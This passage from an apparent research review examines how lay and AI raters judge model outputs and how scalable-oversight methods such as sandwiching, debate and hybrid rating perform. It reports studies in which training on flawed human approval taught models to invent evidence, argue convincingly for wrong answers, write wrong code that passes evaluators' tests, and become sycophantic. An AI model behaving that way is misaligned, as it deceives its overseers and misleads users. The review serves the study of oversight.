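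| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. When answering questions, they became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not the training method.

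The change also affects majority votes. Suppose every wrong answer were equally convincing and evaluators made independent errors. At the rates in the first row, a majority of eleven would approve about 27% of wrong answers before training and about 85% afterwards. By Condorcet's theorem, adding evaluators would make the majority less likely to approve a wrong answer before training, but more likely to do so afterwards.

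The evaluators weren't complete laypeople. Students with Python experience judged the programs, and many of those who judged the questions were teachers, writers or editors. Lack of time was probably a bigger handicap than lack of training, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The study is therefore better evidence about hurried judgment than about untrained judgment, though the two often go together in paid rating work.

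Expert checks made before training can go out of date for the same reason. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and experts find that raters approve 70% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. After training, half the answers are still correct and raters still approve 70% of those, but they now approve 65% of the wrong ones. Overall approval rises from 55.5% to 67.5%. A developer using the old error rates would conclude that about 91% of the answers were correct. To avoid this mistake, experts have to review a fresh sample of the new model's answers.

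### Later evidence on optimization

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common if, among the original model's answers, it goes with higher rewards when those rewards are given weights that rise steeply with the score.

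Suppose raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one prefer agreement 60% of the time. The reward model then gives agreement a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 points. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(optimization strength × 0.41)

The strength is higher when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If the original model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, the trained model does so 27% of the time at a strength of 1, 65% at a strength of 5, and 94% at a strength of 10.

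Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken belief above correction. They added such beliefs to factual questions and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreement scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and on the others it made agreement less common. Optimizing for human preferences can therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others. The researchers generated the answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so the share of affected prompts may differ in ordinary use.

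They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since someone with a misconception will tend to favor the answer that repeats it. If so, Arena's votes are especially prone to this bias, because its visitors judge answers to their own prompts.

A more extreme case is to reward a model for changing people's minds. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training on persuasive success alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Clearer guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded people could improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness. The trade-off between appeal and honesty is therefore not fixed, at least when developers can specify and measure the conduct they want.

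Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive but harder to interpret. Arena used AI search agents to check over two million claims from answers on its site. Models that won more votes were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls votes and accuracy "largely orthogonal". Nearly all developers' vote scores rose over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more accurate. But developers train on much besides votes, and visitors may have changed what they ask.

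Accuracy alone isn't the right target either, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site added a ranking in July 2026 that accounts for factual accuracy. By default, accuracy counts for 25% and votes for 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the site's accuracy checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people.

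### Better information, rubrics and checkable tasks

Evidence on citations partly supports the idea that better-informed raters would reward better answers. In *Search Arena* (2025), users favored answers with more citations even when the sources were irrelevant. The estimated effect on votes was 0.29 for a supporting citation and 0.27 for an irrelevant one. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, and preferred fewer citations overall. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, also preferred fewer citations. The platform's early data came from experts.

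The two results are consistent, because raters can see only part of a citation's quality. Anyone can see that a reference is missing from the list, but a rater has to open the source to check whether it supports the claim. Raters may check this if they have more time, or if an AI tool shows them the relevant passage. Even the more careful judges of research answers strongly favored longer ones, and length changed an answer's chance of winning by an estimated 21.4 percentage points.

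Another response is to have experts write a rubric, a list of specific criteria that raters check one by one. Specialists applying narrow pass-or-fail criteria in *MKA* agreed almost perfectly. But the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues missed 40% of the endorsements even though they were using a simplified version of the researchers' rubric. A rubric lists what to look for, which isn't enough for raters who can't recognise it. An answer's appeal can also still influence how raters judge any quality the experts forgot to list.

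Developers don't need human opinions on tasks with checkable answers. They can reward a model for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests, as the successful comparison by Wen and colleagues shows, but the check has to be thorough. In their study, one program written after training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training failed an evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Other tasks, such as consoling someone without misleading them, have no answer key.

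### Modelling the raters during training

Developers can also try to correct for the raters themselves, most simply by selecting them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two influential 2022 projects. Ouyang and colleagues filtered raters by agreement, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic removed only a few very poor ones. Bai's team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good value as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

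Zhao, Rush and Goyal show in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that rankings on open platforms become unreliable when only 10% of the votes are poor, whether the voters are apathetic or malicious.

Instead of excluding such raters, a reward model can estimate how reliable each one is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several studies that add a number for each rater's reliability or expertise. In a common form of this model, the chance of preferring A becomes

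1 / (1 + e^(−reliability × (r_A − r_B)))

When two answers have similar scores, one choice by a rater with a reliability of 2 provides as much information about the scores as 16 choices by a rater with a reliability of 0.5.

Weighting raters can remove a good deal of noise, but the measured gains for preference labels are small so far. In the test by Ai and colleagues, weighting AI raters improved their predictions of GPT-4's preferences by only 1.5 percentage points. The test didn't include training a model on the labels, so it doesn't show whether weighting would produce a better one.

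Shared appeal also distorts these reliability estimates, just as shared errors do when raters label items. In the earlier example, an expert who ignored appeal would respond to only half of the variation in the scores. The reward model would therefore produce a lower reliability estimate for the expert than for a lay rater who responded to both quality and appeal.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modeling evaluators' beliefs as well as their reliability. Suppose an evaluator approves a program after it passes three tests. A standard reward model treats the approval as evidence that the program is good. With a model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developer could instead infer that the evaluator wants correct programs and thinks this one is correct, and then reward correctness itself, even where the evaluator was mistaken.

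Different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same rating. For example, the evaluator may have overlooked a rare bug, or noticed it and not cared. Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains, and they suggest using the internal representations of AI models to imitate evaluators' beliefs. Their work is mainly theoretical, and they describe the practical method as a preliminary proposal.

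## Giving lay raters AI help, and combining them with AI raters

Correcting for raters' mistaken beliefs is difficult, so other researchers try to help raters make fewer mistakes. The obvious way is to give raters advice from an AI model that is more accurate on the subject than they are. But raters then have to decide when to trust the advice, which can be as hard as judging the original item.

### Sandwiching

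In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether such help works. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use or train the model to do the task, and experts take part only at the end, to check the result. If non-experts can reliably get expert-quality work out of the model, the same method might still work with models that know more than any expert, whose work nobody could check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such models scalable oversight. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software, with users who can't fully specify what they want or verify what the model builds.

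In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified version. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another group answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Every question had four options.

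| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, with the best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either alone, but worse than experts. They were also overconfident. When their combined confidence in an exam answer reached its maximum of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. The experiment was small by design, with five people on each task and 100 questions in each test. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group, who had done far better than the others without help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't have that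 feedback.

### Deference or judgment

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suggest that much of the gain on exam questions may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Participants' accuracy was highest when they did not consult the model, and it fell as conversations got longer.

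By a rough calculation, accepting the model's answers to questions they didn't know would have brought participants' score to 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. Participants scored 57.2% alone, so if they either knew an answer or guessed among the four options, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked the exam questions directly, and the calculation assumes that it did equally well on the questions participants didn't know. It probably did worse on questions that people found hard, so participants may have added some judgment of their own.

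For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72.0%, well below the measured 76.8%. Participants there often asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story. This lets someone who hasn't read the story catch the model's mistakes, which they couldn't do by deferring to it. Deferring also stops helping once the supervisor has no knowledge to add to the model's.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with difficult two-option questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. In the second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time,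 and those without it 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many took finding nothing that contradicted an answer as evidence for it. Specialists reviewed the AI-written questions for the items GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better guidance might therefore have helped, and both models are old. Still, letting lay raters search for evidence may not improve their judgments when they start from an answer they know is usually right. In the earlier finding that searching improved judgments of news, raters started from an article.

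### Fact-checking AI answers

Google DeepMind has studied AI help for raters who check facts. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes the project as a sandwich, in which an AI assistant is better at checking facts than paid raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

The team combined two methods. Rater assistance shows people some of an AI system's work while they judge an item. Hybridization sends each item to whichever rater, human or AI, is more likely to judge it correctly.

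The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which carefully chosen raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater ran 50 times on each sentence, each time searching the web, picking out quotations and giving a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The hybrid system used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the lay majority's answer otherwise.

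| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One lay rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five lay raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater and unassisted lay majority | 89.3% |
| AI rater and assisted lay majority | 91.3% |

The gain from hybridization over AI alone is

share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on those items − AI's accuracy on them)

The system sent people 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. The lay majority was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, a 10.8-point difference that raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. The lay raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they still helped because the AI's confidence indicated where it was less accurate. With assistance, the lay majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which more than doubled the gain.

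### Measuring over-reliance

An AI assistant can make raters more accurate on items where it is right and less accurate on items where it is wrong, so an average can hide the harm it does. Jain and colleagues therefore measured these cases separately. They defined over-reliance as how much raters' accuracy fell, compared with working alone, on items the assistant got wrong, and under-reliance as how often raters were still wrong on items the assistant got right.

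They compared nine ways of showing raters the AI's work against giving them no help. Showing its quotations, reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but cut the odds of a correct rating roughly in half when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled. Showing only the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

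This was the only display that improved overall accuracy significantly. With nine displays, one such result could be luck. The 91.3% in the table comes from a later round open to people who had already taken part, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In another of the team's experiments, raters had become better at the task and assistance no longer helped. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to report results, which tends to make a hybrid system look better than it is.

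### Less gain on other tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 lay participants on exam questions, factual searches, long documents and conversations that might involve deception. They chose their cut-offs on separate data. On 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, the lay majority 49.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%, or about four more items than the AI alone.

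The lay majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a system that always knew which to trust could have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors, and on the items about deception it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The study was too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain was real, so hybridization may still work on these tasks. The results do show that the method depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong, which may be hardest in the cases that matter most for safety.

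Xu and colleagues also tried showing lay raters the AI's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, for the items on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's preferred answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It was not over-reliance by the measure Jain and colleagues used, because the help did not make people less accurate where the AI was wrong, though it mostly failed to make them more accurate there.

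Dividing questions into smaller parts worked for some factual searches and long documents, but not for detecting deception, because people can't catch a problem that the AI leaves out of their subtasks. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI wrote subtasks about gardening advice but none about whether a speaker was behaving suspiciously.

### Judging between AI debaters

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides between them. Each debater can win by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may not need to find them alone. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

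*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from lay people on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. In the debates, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

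The rise is weak evidence that the debates helped. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for the 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68% and includes the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who changed their minds at random would also move from 41% towards 50%, while a group that started at 51%, as the consultancy group did, would barely move. Another group of judges provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read debates, although this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

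Combining judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss a debate with one another before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which fits the earlier evidence that discussion seldom removes shared misconceptions.

In earlier experiments, as Carro and colleagues summarize them, short debates did not improve people's answers to questions about long texts. Debates did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without this advantage, judges who read debates did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. In other work, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. One of Jain and colleagues' nine displays was a one-round debate. It neither helped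 raters when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because it was twice as long as any other display and people ignored it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that lay judges' verdicts also depended on how debaters presented their arguments and which side spoke first.

Consultancy is an easy method to beat, because the AI argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison, in which the AI simply gives its best answer. They knew of no published test in which human judges using debate, consultancy or any similar method had been more accurate than a leading model's own best answers. In the study by Carro and colleagues, five AI models answered the questions correctly 85 to 93% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than the human judges did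 after reading one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a smaller gap. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time and AI judges given human-like profiles up to 78.5%. Debate between AI systems is therefore worth using mainly when there is reason to doubt that an AI will report its best answer honestly.

### Crowd workers and AI raters on the same tasks

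AI raters are also an alternative to lay raters for routine labelling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. All three, PhD students with political science training, labelled 100 texts per study without discussing them. Thirteen AI models followed the same written rules.

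On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed best, Krippendorff's alpha among them averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. Models and people also tended to disagree about the same texts. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's rules more clearly, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too.

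They then had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts from each study, including 10 on which the AI models had disagreed. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less than the models did on both groups of tasks. Nakamura and colleagues measured each model's agreement separately. If they also measured each crowd worker's agreement separately, a majority vote of the roughly eleven workers on each task might have come closer to the researchers' labels.

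The study's benchmark is also fairly easy to match, because the three coders had no practice or training for these particular tasks. Still, the result removes one common reason for hiring a crowd on tasks like these, which was that automatic methods were worse than noisy lay labels.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model could replace a person in a group of raters without noticeably changing the group's alpha, a measure of agreement. The researchers replaced each person in turn with the model's labels for the same items and recalculated alpha. The change was small enough to count as equivalent for film ratings, but not for judgments of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The PolitiFact result doesn't prove that the model differs from human raters, since a test can fail to show equivalence without showing a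 difference. Nor does equivalence on the film ratings prove that the model's labels are accurate.

### What lay raters still add

Lay raters can be less accurate than an AI and still be useful, but only if they make different errors. In the fact-checking experiment, the earlier formula for optimal weights gives the AI a weight of 1.96 for its accuracy of 87.7%, and the lay majority 1.42 for its 80.6%. If these weights were fixed, the AI's rating would be used in every disagreement and the lay ratings would be useless. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, the weights are 0.43 for the AI and 0.91 for the lay majority, so the lay majority's rating should be used when the two disagree.

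Comparing lay ratings with an AI's can also show which items an expert should review. Suppose an AI is right on 88% of yes-or-no items, a lay rater is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 27% of the items, which will include 80% of the AI's errors. When they agree, the AI will be wrong only about 3% of the time. A second AI rater would be less useful for this if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first. Kohli's nine models shared so many mistakes that they were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

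Real lay errors are only partly independent of AI errors. In the study by Jain and colleagues, lay accuracy fell from 80.6% overall to 71.3% on the sentences where the AI was unsure, so people found many of the same sentences hard. Xu and colleagues found clearer differences in conversations that might involve deception. People noticed signs of manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI noticed technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. The lay majority was more accurate than the AI on only one set of items in the study (83.3%, compared with 81.7%).

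Jain and colleagues argue that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. An AI model may predict a typical viewer's rating of a film very well, but a viewer who dislikes the film hasn't made a mistake. Preferences also change, so even a good prediction needs checking against what people say now.

This authority is limited. A patient can say she wants an honest answer but may be unable to tell whether she got one. Paid raters can speak only for themselves, so their judgments of whether an answer would suit teenagers or cancer patients are predictions that could be wrong. What people say they prefer can also depend on how they are asked. Asking raters separately what they want and whether an answer provides it would at least show which part of their judgment needs expert checking.

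### When paid raters use AI themselves

Both of these contributions disappear if raters pass their work to an AI model, and people paid by the task have an obvious reason to do so. Researchers now take precautions against this. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their survey and added checks for bots and careless answers. Recchia and colleagues told their freelancers not to use tools such as ChatGPT. These precautions don't show how common the practice is, and they can't rule it out, because a worker can still photograph the screen.

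Copying from an AI may make individual raters more accurate, but it makes the crowd's errors less independent. If nine of thirty raters copy the same model, and all the errors are equally large and otherwise independent, the average of all thirty ratings is only about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

The damage is worse when lay ratings serve as a check on AI. In the example of the AI that is right on 88% of items, suppose 30% of the lay labels are copies of its verdicts. Disagreements then reveal only 56% of its errors instead of 80%, and undetected errors rise from 2.4% to 5.3% of all items. Agreement between people and the AI also rises, so the system appears to work better.

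Copying also corrupts preference data, because the developer receives an AI model's guess about what people like instead of the rater's own preference. Reliability weighting may give copiers more weight, because they agree with one another. A platform could look for copying by adding items on which popular models make a known, unusual mistake and counting how many raters make the same one.
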